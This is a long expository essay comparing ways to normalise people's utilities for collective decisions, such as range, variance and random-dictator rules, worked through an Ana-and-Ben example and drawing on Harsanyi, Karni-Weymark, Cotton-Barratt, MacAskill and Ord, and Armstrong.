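Dhillon (1995) uses a related set of axioms in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, dropping continuity and strengthening the Pareto condition. If we split the population into two groups, and each group's collective ranking puts p at least as high as q, then society's ranking must do so too. All six formulas satisfy this condition because each calculates a person's spread from that person's utilities alone. They are also anonymous, so, as with the earlier axioms, only the redundancy condition rules any of them out.

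Dhillon published a version of this work in 1998. Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to one of its results, and they do not know whether the main theorem can be repaired. Karni and Weymark also treat the question as open.

Börgers and Choo offer a simpler proof from similar axioms. They imagine observing a planner's choices and look for two gambles, p and q, such that Ana prefers p, Ben prefers q, and the planner and everybody else are indifferent. They measure Ana's gain from getting p instead of q by the increase in her chance of her best outcome, rather than her worst, that she would value equally. They measure Ben's loss in the same way. If Ana gains 20 percentage points and Ben loses 10, the planner's indifference means that a percentage point for Ben counts twice as much as one for Ana. Under relative utilitarianism, a percentage point always counts the same for everyone.

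Besides the Pareto condition, the proof uses three axioms, and each does a separate job:

- **Separability**: the rate between two people depends only on the preferences of those two. If there are at least three people, it follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences.
- **Invariance**: the rate stays the same when one person revalues a redundant option and it remains redundant. It follows that each person's weight on the 0-to-1 scale is a constant, whatever that person prefers.
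- **Anonymity**: swapping people's preferences swaps the rates accordingly. It follows that the constants are equal.

Invariance is such a strong condition because we can turn any set of preferences into any other by moving one option at a time, always leaving some other option at the top and another at the bottom. If none of these moves changes a person's weight, the whole sequence leaves it unchanged. Suppose Ben comes to like d more, raising its utility from 5 to 8. Variance normalisation would cut the weight of each of his points by about 9%, since his utilities are now more spread out. Under invariance, the weight must stay the same, because a and c still mark the ends of his scale.

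The proof therefore establishes the range as the unit before it uses anonymity. Without anonymity, Ana could count for twice as much as Ben, but the unit for both would still be their range. Dhillon reads her own axioms differently and singles out anonymity as the source of comparability, since it rules out different scales for different people. Anonymity does rule out giving Ana a scale twice as generous as Ben's, but it gives no reason to choose ranges over standard deviations.

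Börgers and Choo ask what a planner's choices would reveal. They make no ethical claim for their axioms, whose normative plausibility they regard as irrelevant to that question. Their theorem requires more than six times as many options as people, and excludes cases in which two people have identical preferences. They do not find the first requirement unreasonable, since there are probably far more conceivable ways to write the United States income tax code than there are citizens.

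### One person's best, everyone else's worst

In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, Segal (2000) derives range normalisation in a more concrete setting, where a society has to divide a stock of goods. The key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad, whoever that person is. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, and let M be a person's utility from getting everything. If Ana gets everything, the weighted total is her weight times her M, and if Ben gets everything, it is his weight times his M. The axiom requires these totals to be equal, so each person's weight must be proportional to 1/M.

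Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use a more abstract version of a dictatorship. They call an option polar if it is best for one person and worst for everyone else. In the running example, a is polar for Ana and c is polar for Ben. If a and c were the only options, symmetry would make them equally good, because swapping the two people and then swapping the names of the two options gives back the original situation. If a and c are still equally good when b and d are available, then b must be above c, because the Pareto condition already places b above a.

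This is the simplest argument for b, but it depends on the assumption that a and c remain equally ranked when b and d are added. Adding them breaks the symmetry, because Ana then has a second option as good as her favourite, while Ben's second choice is only halfway up his scale. Peitler and Schlag need an axiom to set this difference aside. It requires that removing comparable options not change the ranking of the rest. An option is comparable if each person finds some gamble over the remaining options equally good, though the gamble can differ from person to person. Both b and d are comparable to a and c, so the axiom lets us delete them, compare a with c, and put them back. Anyone who thinks the middle of Ben's scale should affect his weight will reject the axiom.

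### Equal strength, equal weight

Karni and Weymark work with one fixed set of preferences, as Harsanyi did, and add a single axiom. They begin by defining strength of preference. For any gamble p, let Φ(p) be the chance of a person's best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, that the person likes exactly as much as p. The person's strength of preference for p over q is

Φ(p) − Φ(q).

Ana prefers b to c with strength 1, because b is her best outcome and c is her worst. Ben prefers c to b with strength 0.9. These numbers also measure how much probability of their best outcome a person would give up to have one gamble instead of another.

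The impartiality axiom applies when two people disagree about p and q and everybody else is indifferent. If one of them prefers p to q as strongly as the other prefers q to p, then p and q are equally good collectively. Karni and Weymark limit the axiom to conflicts between two people because they expect ethical judgments about such cases to be more secure than judgments about larger groups.

The proof that the weights are equal takes four steps.

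1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the collective ranking follows a sum W that contains w₁Φ₁ for Ana, w₂Φ₂ for Ben, and similar terms for everyone else, with positive weights.
2. There are gambles p and q over which Ana and Ben have opposite preferences of equal strength while everyone else is indifferent. To construct them, take a pair of gambles that only Ana cares about and another pair that only Ben cares about. If the difference within one pair is larger, shrink it by mixing its better gamble with its worse one. Then let p be an even chance of Ana's better gamble or Ben's worse one, and let q be an even chance of Ana's worse gamble or Ben's better one.
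3. By the impartiality axiom, W(p) = W(q). Everyone else's terms cancel, which leaves w₁[Φ₁(p) − Φ₁(q)] = w₂[Φ₂(q) − Φ₂(p)].
4. The two brackets are equal and greater than zero, so w₁ = w₂. The same argument works for every other pair of people, so all the weights are equal.

The collective ranking therefore orders options by the sum of everyone's 0-to-1 utilities. With only Ana and Ben, we can use a and c as the two gambles, since Ana prefers a to c with strength 1 and Ben prefers c to a equally strongly.

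### The same proof in standard deviations

The same steps work if we define strength of preference as the difference in a person's utilities divided by the standard deviation of that person's utilities over the options, instead of by the range from worst to best. Harsanyi's theorem holds for any choice of scale, so step 1 still works. Step 2 uses only the fact that a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, and steps 3 and 4 are algebra. The collective ranking then follows the sum of everyone's utilities, each divided by its standard deviation, which is variance normalisation.

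Ana's standard deviation is 5 points and Ben's is about 3.94. Ana prefers a to c by 2 standard deviations, but Ben prefers c to a by 2.54, so the two options no longer tie. We can construct a balanced conflict by comparing a with a gamble that gives about a 57% chance of c and otherwise d. In moving from a to this gamble, Ana loses 10 points and Ben gains 7.87, which is 2 standard deviations for each of them. The impartiality axiom makes a and the gamble equally good, so each of Ben's points counts for 10/7.87, or about 1.27, of Ana's, which makes c better than a.

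Any other measure of spread would produce its own normalisation in the same way. The axiom requires equal treatment of equally strong preferences, and the definition of strength determines whose preferences are equally strong. In 2003 Karni published a version that separates the axiom from the definition of strength. It assumes a relation that identifies which conflicts have equal merit on both sides, but does not specify the basis for that relation.

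Karni and Weymark recognise that people's preferences do not require their measure, and they give three reasons for using it. First, von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it plausible to measure intensity of preference by differences in probability. Second, the measure makes gambles easy to evaluate, because we need only know the utilities of the sure outcomes. Third, if Ana and Ben have equally strong opposing preferences over p and q, the measure implies that they also have equally strong opposing preferences over any two mixtures of p and q.

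These reasons work well against the rivals Karni and Weymark have in mind, such as using the square root of Φ for one person and the cube for another, but much less well against the standard deviation. The second and third reasons hold equally for any unit that multiplies all of a person's utility differences by the same number. The first reason supports the range only if the best and worst options are the right ones to use in measuring probabilities, which someone who prefers another formula disputes.

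Karni and Weymark describe all three defences as contentious and call their choice of a measure of strength a normative judgment. They appeal to Robbins's postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction, and accept that their rule treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if their capacities differ. They also say they have not offered a compelling argument for using relative utilitarianism. Their theorem makes the judgment easier to locate, because anyone who accepts the other premises but objects to the result must object to the measure.

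### An option nobody would choose

Suppose someone adds a fifth option, e, which Ana rates at −10 and Ben at 0. Ana rates it below every other option and Ben rates no option lower, so nobody would choose it. But it doubles Ana's range from 10 to 20, which halves the weight of each of her points.

| Option | Ana, without e | Ana, with e | Ben | Total without e | Total with e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
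| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | **1.1** | 1.1 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | **1.5** |
| d | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| e | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0.0 |

The winner switches from b to c, although Ana and Ben feel the same as before about a, b, c and d. If Ben drafts the list of options, he can get the result he wants by including something that Ana would hate. The redundancy condition does not prevent this, because no gamble over the first four options is as bad for Ana as e. Max minus mean, the other formula that had selected b, also switches to c.

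Arrow noticed this defect in the zero-one rule in 1951 and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory", as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) recall in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that a similar problem arises when a new option becomes one person's favourite, and compare it to a known weakness of the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

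Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the problem with e by measuring ranges over the Pareto frontier, which consists of the options and gambles where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Since e is not on the frontier, adding it changes nothing. Their rule is the only one that satisfies six axioms, including a version of independence. Under that axiom, removing options doesn't change comparisons as long as each person's best outcome, and their worst outcome on the frontier, stay the same. If we replace "worst outcome on the frontier" with "worst outcome", the same kind of argument leads to relative utilitarianism, because the worst outcome used in the axiom becomes the bottom of the scale.

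For Ana and Ben, the frontier is a straight line from b to c. Ana's range along it is 10 and Ben's is 9, so k is exactly 10/9 and b and c tie. Losing options can still affect the result if they are on the frontier. Suppose we add an option that Ana rates at 10.5 and Ben at 0. It is on the frontier because nothing else is as good for Ana. The ranges become 10.5 and 10, k falls to 1.05, and b wins with a total of 11.05, against 10.5 for both c and the new option.

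Dhillon and Mertens deal with the problem by computing the normalisation over a very broad option set, which they assume includes each person's best and worst alternatives within a "universal" set. Adding e to the present decision then makes no difference, because the scale already reflects e if e is possible at all. An example by David Pearce, which Peitler and Schlag retell, supports looking beyond the present decision. Five children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the option set contains only x and y, range normalisation gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1. If it also contains outcomes in which one of the other children dies, losing a single toy is only a tiny fraction of each child's range, and y has the higher total.

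Peitler and Schlag show that normalising over a narrow or a broad option set corresponds to weakening a different condition of Arrow's theorem. Besides the independence of irrelevant alternatives, Arrow implicitly assumed that removing options from the menu leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Weakening this implicit assumption while keeping independence leads to range normalisation over the present menu, whereas weakening independence instead leads to range normalisation over everything that is possible in the setting. They recommend the menu for bargaining, where people should be able to disregard proposals they would never accept, and the whole setting for public policy, where a series of decisions should be consistent. In their view, adopting either rule means making an explicit normative judgment about what may matter, and a planner free to tailor the context to each case could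 justify almost any choice.

A broad option set still requires someone to decide what counts as possible. If e is possible but happens to be unavailable today, c wins, whereas b wins if e is not possible at all. Ana and Ben have opposite interests in that decision.

### Relabelling the outcomes

In some cases symmetry fixes the exchange rate without any dispute about ranges and standard deviations. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an agent that is unsure which of two utility functions, u and v, to maximise. Suppose that after some rescaling the two functions assign the same list of numbers to the options in a different order. In Armstrong's example the numbers are −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. We can then redescribe u and v as one utility function over outcomes, combined with uncertainty about which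 option leads to which outcome. Expected utility theory already covers uncertainty of that kind. If u has probability p, the agent should maximise

p × u + (1 − p) × v.

People are in the analogous position when their utilities have the same shape. If Ben had rated a, b, c and d at 0, 10, 10 and 0, his list would have contained the same numbers as Ana's, and all six formulas would have set k at 1 and selected b.

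Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the paper with the six formulas, commented on the post that he suspected Armstrong was "getting something for nothing". He guessed that the hidden assumption was in how Armstrong paired options with outcomes, and that a different pairing would generally lead to a different recommendation. Armstrong replied that every pairing leads to the same one. That seems right, since a new pairing changes only the names of the outcomes, and each option keeps its values under u and v.

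But Armstrong makes an assumption earlier, in rescaling the functions until their lists match. Doubling v would describe the same preferences equally well, but the lists would no longer match. By choosing the scale on which they do, we assume that each place on the list is worth the same under both functions. This is hard to fault if we know nothing about the two people except their preferences, because those differ only in which option occupies which place. Evidence that Ben feels everything twice as intensely as Ana would be a reason to reject the assumption.

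The argument also covers few cases. For example, no rescaling turns Ben's actual list of 0, 1, 5 and 10 into Ana's list of 0, 0, 10 and 10. Armstrong accepts that the argument is only suggestive and does not prove that we should normalise each function separately in general.

### Mirror-image preferences

Symmetry can also count against particular formulas. Suppose a third person, Cara, has preferences opposite to Ben's, so that her utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 9, 0 and 5. Whatever Ben gains from a change, Cara loses on the same scale, even when the options are gambles. If only Ben and Cara had a stake in a decision, it would be odd for a supposedly neutral formula to always side with the same person.

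Max minus mean makes the collective ranking identical to Cara's. Ben's favourite is 6 points above his average and Cara's is 4 points above hers, so each of Cara's points counts for one and a half of Ben's. Mean minus min reverses the two spreads, which makes the collective ranking identical to Ben's. Anonymity does not rule out either formula. The range rule, the variance rule and the two rules based on absolute differences give Ben and Cara the same spread, so their gains and losses cancel and all four options tie.

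Someone might reject this mirror-image test because they think avoiding a single terrible outcome deserves more weight than securing a single excellent one. Cara has one option far below the rest, while Ben has one far above. That person could use max minus mean to apply this view, but could not defend the formula as neutral between Ben and Cara. Four of the six formulas pass the test, and those four still disagree about b and c.

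## Giving every stakeholder equal influence

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord appeal to the principle of equal say to choose between the remaining formulas. They state the principle for moral theories, not for people. If a decision-maker finds two theories equally credible, both should in some sense have equal influence over what that person does. They admit that this initial statement is vague.

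Proponents of equal influence want a principle for choosing a common scale because a careless choice can give one theory control of almost every decision. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we put the two on one scale by assuming that they agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, then in a world of billions, any decision that affects the size of the population has huge stakes on the total view and tiny stakes on the average view. Even someone nearly certain of average utilitarianism would almost always have to act on total utilitarianism. If we assume instead that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view dominates.

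One objection to the principle is that a theory can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way, even if it then loses. People can be treated unfairly, so the principle has a firmer basis when applied to them, a case the paper discusses only in passing.

### Clustered preferences and rare extremes

The paper argues against range normalisation by comparing two kinds of theory. On some theories, nearly every option falls into one of two clusters, such as the permissible and the forbidden. On others, most options are about equally good, with a few extremely good or bad exceptions.

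In the paper's example, a murderer is at Sophie's door, and a lie would save her family. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the first theory as a fall from the best of these outcomes to the worst is on the second. Saving her family is worth only a tiny fraction of that on the utilitarian theory, so Sophie must not lie. The same would follow even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

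The same thing can happen between people. Suppose Dev and Ella are choosing among a hundred designs for a park. Dev cares only about whether the park has a playground, which half the designs include, so he gives 1 to fifty designs and 0 to the rest. Ella gives 1 to a design she loves, 0 to a design she hates and 0.5 to the other 98. Both sets of utilities have a range of 1. When Dev and Ella disagree about a pair of designs, Dev's utilities differ by 1 and Ella's by 0.5, unless the pair is her favourite and the one she hates, in which case hers also differ by 1 and the two designs tie. So under range normalisation, Ella's preference decides only between designs that Dev rates equally.

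The other three formulas that pass the mirror-image test give Ella's points more weight than Dev's.

| Rule | Dev's points per point of Ella's | How many people like Dev half a point of Ella's can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | 7.1 | 3 |
| Mean absolute difference | 25.3 | 12 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 50 | 24 |

Intuition gives little guidance on whether Ella should be able to outvote three people like Dev or two dozen. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also find their intuitions unclear here, and turn to two formal definitions of influence.

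### Influence as distance from indifference

Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no effect on the total. If we divide Ben's utilities by larger and larger numbers, they approach complete indifference and his influence shrinks towards zero. This suggests measuring a stakeholder's influence by how far their normalised utilities are from indifference. Giving everyone equal influence would then mean making this distance the same for everyone.

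To define the distance, we can treat Ben's utilities for a, b, c and d as the coordinates of a point, (0, 1, 10, 5), in a space with one dimension per option. Points with the same number in every place, (t, t, t, t), represent indifference and form a straight line. Ben's influence is the distance from his point to the nearest point on that line, which depends on how we measure distance.

- **Euclidean distance** is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The nearest t is Ben's mean, 4, and the distance is √(16 + 9 + 36 + 1) = 7.87. Ana's is 10. In general this distance is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options, so equalising it gives variance normalisation and a k of 1.27.
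- **The sum metric** adds up the absolute differences. The nearest t is the median, 3, and the distance is 14 for Ben and 20 for Ana. Equalising it gives the rule based on mean absolute deviation from the median, with a k of 1.43.
- **The maximum metric** counts only the largest difference. The nearest t is halfway between the best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range, which is 5 for both people. Equalising it gives range normalisation, with a k of 1.

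These metrics differ in how much extra influence a person gets by caring about more things. Suppose one person gives one option a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives two options a utility of 1 and the rest 0. If there are many options, the second person is about twice as far from indifference on the sum metric, about 1.4 times as far on the Euclidean metric and no further on the maximum metric. We cannot use equal say to choose between the metrics, because that choice is part of defining equal say.

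There are also infinitely many metrics in between, because we can raise the differences to any power from 1 upwards, add them and take the corresponding root. For Ana and Ben, a power of 5 gives a k of 1.12, which selects c, and a power of 6 gives a k of 1.10, which selects b.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do not think this argument alone establishes variance normalisation. They use it to exclude max minus mean and mean minus min, and they consider three metrics the most natural: the two at the ends of the family, and the Euclidean one because it alone treats all directions equally. It is doubtful that this last property matters here, though it is attractive in geometry. The axes of this space are options, so swapping two axes just swaps two options, which leaves every metric in the family unchanged. Rotating the axes by 30 degrees would replace the options with mathematical blends of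 them, and nobody has a reason to care whether influence stays the same under that rotation.

### Influence as voting power

The second definition comes from voting theory, where a person's voting power is the chance of casting the deciding vote if everyone else is equally likely to vote in every possible way. To adapt this to utilities, imagine adding up the normalised utilities of a large crowd and then including Ben with a very small weight p. He changes the choice between two options x and y only if the crowd is almost evenly divided, with a gap between its totals smaller than about p times his own gap. For small p, the chance of so close a result is proportional to his gap:

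chance that Ben tips the choice ∝ |u(x) − u(y)|.

Adding this up over all pairs of options gives his overall chance of being decisive. Ana's gaps over the six pairs add up to 40 and Ben's to 34, so their chances are equal when k is 40/34, or about 1.18. This is the rule based on mean absolute difference.

But a chance of being decisive counts trivial victories and vital ones equally. People also care how much they gain when they tip a decision, so the paper's preferred version multiplies the chance by the gain:

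expected gain ∝ |u(x) − u(y)| × |u(x) − u(y)| = (u(x) − u(y))².

The squared gaps add up to 400 for Ana and 248 for Ben. Doubling someone's scale doubles both the chance and the measured gain, which quadruples their product, so the exchange rate is the square root of 400/248, or 1.27. For any set of utilities, the sum of squared gaps equals the number of options times the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so people with equal expected gains also have equal variances.

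Measuring the gain requires a unit, which is what we set out to find. The paper therefore requires us to measure the gain on the same scale we use to make the decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider this a weak constraint, but it affects the result. If we instead measured each person's gain as a share of the distance from their worst option to their best, equal expected gains would require k to be 400/248, or 1.61, rather than the square root of that ratio. Somebody who thinks ranges are the right measure of gain would therefore end up with neither range nor variance normalisation.

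The proof also assumes that every option is equally likely to have the crowd's support, and that the presence of one option in a decision carries no information about which others are present. Real populations don't meet these conditions. If almost everyone in a town opposes closing the hospital, a resident whose strongest preferences concern the hospital will hardly ever change a decision about it. That resident has an equal say in the theorem's sense but very little influence in practice. Because the proof covers only a tiny added weight, it suits a decision with thousands of stakeholders much better than one between Ana and Ben, who each have half the weight.

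### Support from both arguments

Variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments can support, and each does so in the version that the paper treats as most natural. The paper therefore tentatively concludes that variance normalisation is the best of the statistical rules. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) makes a stronger claim, that under either precise definition of equal say, only variance gives each theory its equal say. The earlier paper's proofs do not support this stronger claim, because they also yield the range rule and the two rules based on absolute differences under other metrics or another definition of voting power.

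The voting-power and geometric arguments both lead to variance normalisation, but their agreement is weak evidence for it because both square the differences between utilities. The voting-power argument has a reason for squaring, since a larger difference raises both the chance of tipping a decision and the benefit of doing so. The geometric argument's only reason is the appeal of Euclidean distance, so it adds little. Variance normalisation also violates the axiom about redundant options, which is at least as natural a starting point as a choice of metric.

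### Which options count

Calculating influence under either definition requires a set of options. A narrow set contains only the options in the present decision, so the scale changes from one decision to the next. Ted Lockhart's version of the zero-one rule for moral theories uses a narrow set.

Normalising utilities over a narrow set of options can produce cycles. Suppose 40 people rank z above y above x, 30 rank x above z above y, and 30 rank y above x above z. When only two options are available, a formula can use only which one each person prefers, so every formula reduces to a majority vote. Option y beats x by 70 to 30, z beats y by 70 to 30, and x beats z by 60 to 40. A scale fixed in advance over all three options cannot produce a cycle, because each option then has a single total. If each person's last, second and first choices score 0, 1 and 2 points, the totals are 90 for x, 100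 for y and 110 for z.

Narrow scaling can also leave everybody worse off. Christian Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* reports Sepielli's argument that Lockhart's rule can require a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory the agent takes seriously. The same can happen with people. Suppose three people vote on three proposals, each of which would give two of them 1 point and take 10 from the third, who is a different person each time. Narrow scaling makes every gap the same size, so each proposal passes by two to one, and everyone ends up 8 points down.

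Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore prefer a broad set. They would equalise each theory's expected variance across all the decisions that might ever come up, weighted by how probable each decision was before any evidence came in. This lets one decision matter more than another to the same stakeholder. They concede that this approach is much harder to apply, since we would need to know where today's options fall among all possible ones. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision right, not offering a procedure, but a committee that has to choose between b and c needs a procedure as well.

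The probabilities raise a problem specific to people, who may disagree about which decisions are likely. The paper answers that collective decisions face this difficulty anyway. If people disagree about probabilities, no collective ranking can both be coherent and respect unanimous preferences, so anyone who aggregates their preferences must adopt a single set of probabilities. That seems right, but the choice of probabilities now influences how much each person counts, as well as what the group expects to happen.

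The worked example has so far given every option the same probability, which is not a neutral default. Because of this choice, adding two copies of c lowers k from 1.27 to 1.10 under variance normalisation and makes b the winner. Ana can therefore defeat c by listing it more often.

Dividing the original probability of c among its copies fixes this when the copies are exact, and brings k back to 1.27. If the three listings differ slightly, someone has to decide whether they are one option or three, and that decision affects who wins.

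Probabilities do make variance normalisation less vulnerable to another kind of manipulation. Adding option e, which Ana rates at −10 and Ben at 0, raises k from 1 to 2 under range normalisation, however unlikely e is. Under variance normalisation, if e has a probability of 1% and the other four options share the rest equally, adding it raises k only from 1.27 to 1.32.

### Exaggerated preferences

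MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord set aside worries about strategic voting among moral theories, since a decision-maker knows what each theory recommends. But stakeholders know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and may misreport them.

Range normalisation rewards exaggeration. If Ben has no idea which two options will be the closest contenders, he does best by giving 10 to every option he rates above his average of 4 and 0 to every option below it, so he reports 0, 0, 10 and 10 for a, b, c and d. If Ana reports honestly, all four options tie at 10 points. Breaking the tie at random gives Ben an outcome he rates at 4 on average, whereas an honest report would have given him b, which he rates at 1. If everyone exaggerates this way, the totals show only how many people rate each option above their own average, and the detail about strength of preference is lost.

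Under variance normalisation, if Ben exaggerates one gap, his variance increases and all his other gaps shrink. As long as every pair of options is equally likely to be the one that matters, his best report is proportional to his true utilities. In *Comparing Utilities*, the AI researcher Abram Demski says he thinks this is probably as close as a voting method can get to making honesty the best policy. But it works only if everyone has the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are, and Demski adds that the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned him that real voters' beliefs are nothing like that.

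Ana can exploit the difference. Suppose she knows that the contest is between b and c, while the scale still gives all four options equal probability. If she reports honestly, k is 1.27 and c wins. Suppose she instead pretends to be lukewarm about a and d, reporting 5 for a, 10 for b, 0 for c and 5 for d. Her reported spread drops from 10 to 7.07, so k drops to 0.90. The totals are then 5.0 for a, 10.9 for b, 9.0 for c and 9.5 for d, and she gets b. Under variance normalisation, a stakeholder can therefore gain by feigning indifference about every option except the front-runners.

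A rule that gives honest people an equal say may give more influence to whoever has the best information about the others. Range normalisation has a related weakness, but it is easier to defend against because any voter can sort options into good and bad without forecasting the result.

### Armstrong's axioms

Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three authors, but with a different emphasis. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, the agent is again unsure which utility function to follow. Its options are complete strategies, which are plans for what to do after every possible observation. Armstrong's axioms are roughly as follows.

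- **Relevant data**: two utility functions that give every available strategy the same value are interchangeable.
- **Continuity**: a small change in the probabilities of the utility functions produces only a small change in the result.
- **Individual normalisation**: each function gets its scale without regard to the others, and the agent then adds them, weighted by probability.
- **Symmetry**: relabelling the strategies changes nothing.
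- **Utility reflection**: a function and its exact opposite get the same scale, which is the mirror-image test again.
- **Cloning indifference**: removing one of two strategies that every function rates equally changes nothing.
- **Weak and strong irrelevance**: the result does not depend on whether the agent can observe something that no utility function cares about. The weak axiom covers cases where that is all there is to observe at that point, and the strong one covers cases where other observations are also possible.

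An example shows how normalising by variance conflicts with strong irrelevance. Suppose Ana cares only about what the agent does if it rains, and Ben only about what it does if it stays dry. On dry days, the agent now sees the result of a coin toss and can plan separately for heads and tails, though neither person cares about the coin. Most of the new plans are better for Ben on one side of the coin than on the other. Averaging the two sides brings the plans closer together in value for him, so his standard deviation across all plans falls by a factor of √2, while Ana's stays the same. Ben's preferences therefore gain about 41% in weight. His range does not change, because following his best plan on both sides of the coin is still the best plan overall.

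Armstrong compared five of the six formulas, leaving out the one based on the median, and found that only range normalisation satisfies every axiom. A commenter on the post rejected symmetry, arguing that real strategies have an internal structure that arbitrary relabelling ignores. The commenter also thought that nobody should be able to rig the result by including impossible outcomes that one side considers extremely good or bad. Range normalisation can be rigged this way, even though it satisfies all of Armstrong's axioms.

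Armstrong preferred max minus mean, even though it fails the mirror-image test. He thinks of a scale as making control over a decision worth the same to everyone. The range rule equalises the value of taking the decision away from an enemy who wants the opposite of what you want, while max minus mean equalises the value of taking it away from a process that picks at random. Armstrong saw no good reason for the worst possible outcome to matter, and worried that a scale based on it would invite extortion.

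The result of picking an option at random depends on how we count options, so he later proposed a random dictator instead, where we draw one person by lot and let that person choose. Each person's spread is then the difference between the value they place on getting their own choice for certain and the value they place on the lottery. Adding copies of an option no longer changes the result, and nobody's scale depends on options that no one would choose.

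For Ana and Ben, the rule's result depends on whether Ana would choose a or b as dictator, though she is indifferent between them. If she would choose b, the lottery is worth 5 to her and 5.5 to Ben, the spreads are 5 and 4.5, and k is exactly 10/9, so the result is a tie. If she would choose a, the lottery is worth 5 to each of them, k is 1, and b wins. Ana can therefore secure b, without losing anything, by announcing that she would choose a.

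A random dictator also favours majorities in two ways, as Armstrong recognised. Suppose nine people want x and one wants y. The lottery gives the nine a 90% chance of getting x, so each of them has a spread of 0.1 and the dissenter has a spread of 0.9. Dividing by these spreads makes each member of the majority count nine times as much as the dissenter, in addition to the majority's advantage in numbers.

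### Unequal stakes

Suppose two people care equally about their health, and one of them also cares just as much about music. If health and music vary independently across the options, the standard deviation of the music lover's utility is √2 times the other person's. Variance normalisation then gives the music lover's health about 29% less weight, even though both people care about their health equally.

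Tarsney describes a case with the same structure. Clara is unsure whether only pleasure has value in itself or whether beauty does too. Both of the theories she is considering agree about pleasure, so she can use it as the common unit. If p is her probability that only pleasure matters, and we measure beauty in amounts worth one unit of pleasure on the theory that values both, then the expected value of an option is

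pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty.

No statistical formula is necessary. Variance normalisation would disturb the agreement by scaling down the theory that recognises more kinds of value. Tarsney concludes that we should compare theories by the content they share rather than by the shape of their rankings, but he does not claim this is possible for every pair.

A defender of equal say can answer that the music lover has lost nothing, because the preferences about music also affect decisions. A voter who cares about ten issues does not get more votes than a voter who cares about one. This answer works if the scale is meant to share influence fairly, but not if it is meant to estimate how much people gain. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories truly compare. They defend it mainly for cases where the true comparison would give one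 theory too much power, or where there is no true comparison.

The objection is harder to put aside with people, because we often have a fair idea of who has more to lose. Suppose a city is planning its bus timetable. One resident needs the bus to get to dialysis, and another takes it twice a year. If the option set contains only timetables, both have an equal say over them. If it contains everything the city might decide, the occasional passenger's preferences about buses take up only a small part of a scale that also covers schools, taxes and parking, so the patient gets more influence over the timetable. A broad option set therefore captures some of the difference in stakes. But it can't reflect that the patient might have more at stake across all the city's decisions taken together, because equal say treats those totals as equal whatever the two residents' circumstances.

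## Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

A planner who might turn out to be either the dialysis patient or the occasional passenger would want to know which of them has more at stake, rather than assume that their totals are equal. In 1953 Harsanyi built a theory of impartial judgment on this idea. His impartial observer ranks outcomes as if equally likely to be any of the people affected. Even a selfish observer's ranking would not be biased, because the observer cannot know whose interests to favour. If every such observer reached the same exchange rate between Ana's and Ben's utilities, we would have a good reason to call that rate impartial.

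### The impartial observer theorem

The observer compares extended lotteries, which determine both who the observer will be and what will happen. One example is option b with an even chance of being Ana or Ben. Harsanyi's argument has three conditions.

1. **Expected utility**: the observer's preferences over extended lotteries satisfy the usual axioms. We can therefore write V(x, i) for the value the observer places on being person i in option x, and a lottery is worth the average of these values, weighted by probability.
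2. **The principle of acceptance**: if two lotteries would both make the observer the same person for certain, the observer ranks them as that person does. This is how *The ignorant observer* states the principle.
3. **Equal chances**: when comparing options, the observer has the same probability of being each person.

Consider only the lotteries in which the observer is certain to be Ben. The observer ranks them by the expected value of V, and Ben ranks them by his own expected utility. By the principle of acceptance, the two rankings are the same. Two functions that rank every gamble in the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit, so V must be Ben's utility multiplied by some positive number, plus a constant. The same goes for everybody else:

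V(x, i) = aᵢ × uᵢ(x) + bᵢ.

With n people and equal chances, the value of option x is

[(a₁u₁(x) + b₁) + … + (aₙuₙ(x) + bₙ)] ÷ n.

The constants b₁ to bₙ add the same total to every option, and dividing by n doesn't change the ranking, so the observer ranks options by a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x). For Ana and Ben, the exchange rate k is Ben's factor divided by Ana's. Giving the observer an equal chance of being each person sets the probabilities at 1/n but doesn't restrict the factors a₁ to aₙ.

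Suppose two observers, Farah and Gil, both meet every condition. They agree that being Ana at her worst (option c) is as bad as being Ben at his worst (option a), and they call that value 0. Farah thinks being Ben at his best is as good as being Ana at her best, so her k is 1. Gil thinks being Ben at his best is somewhat better, and his k is 1.2.

| | Farah | Gil |
|---|---|---|
| Being Ana in b | 10 | 10 |
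| Being Ben in b | 1 | 1.2 |
| **Even chance of either, in b** | **5.5** | 5.6 |
| Being Ana in c | 0 | 0 |
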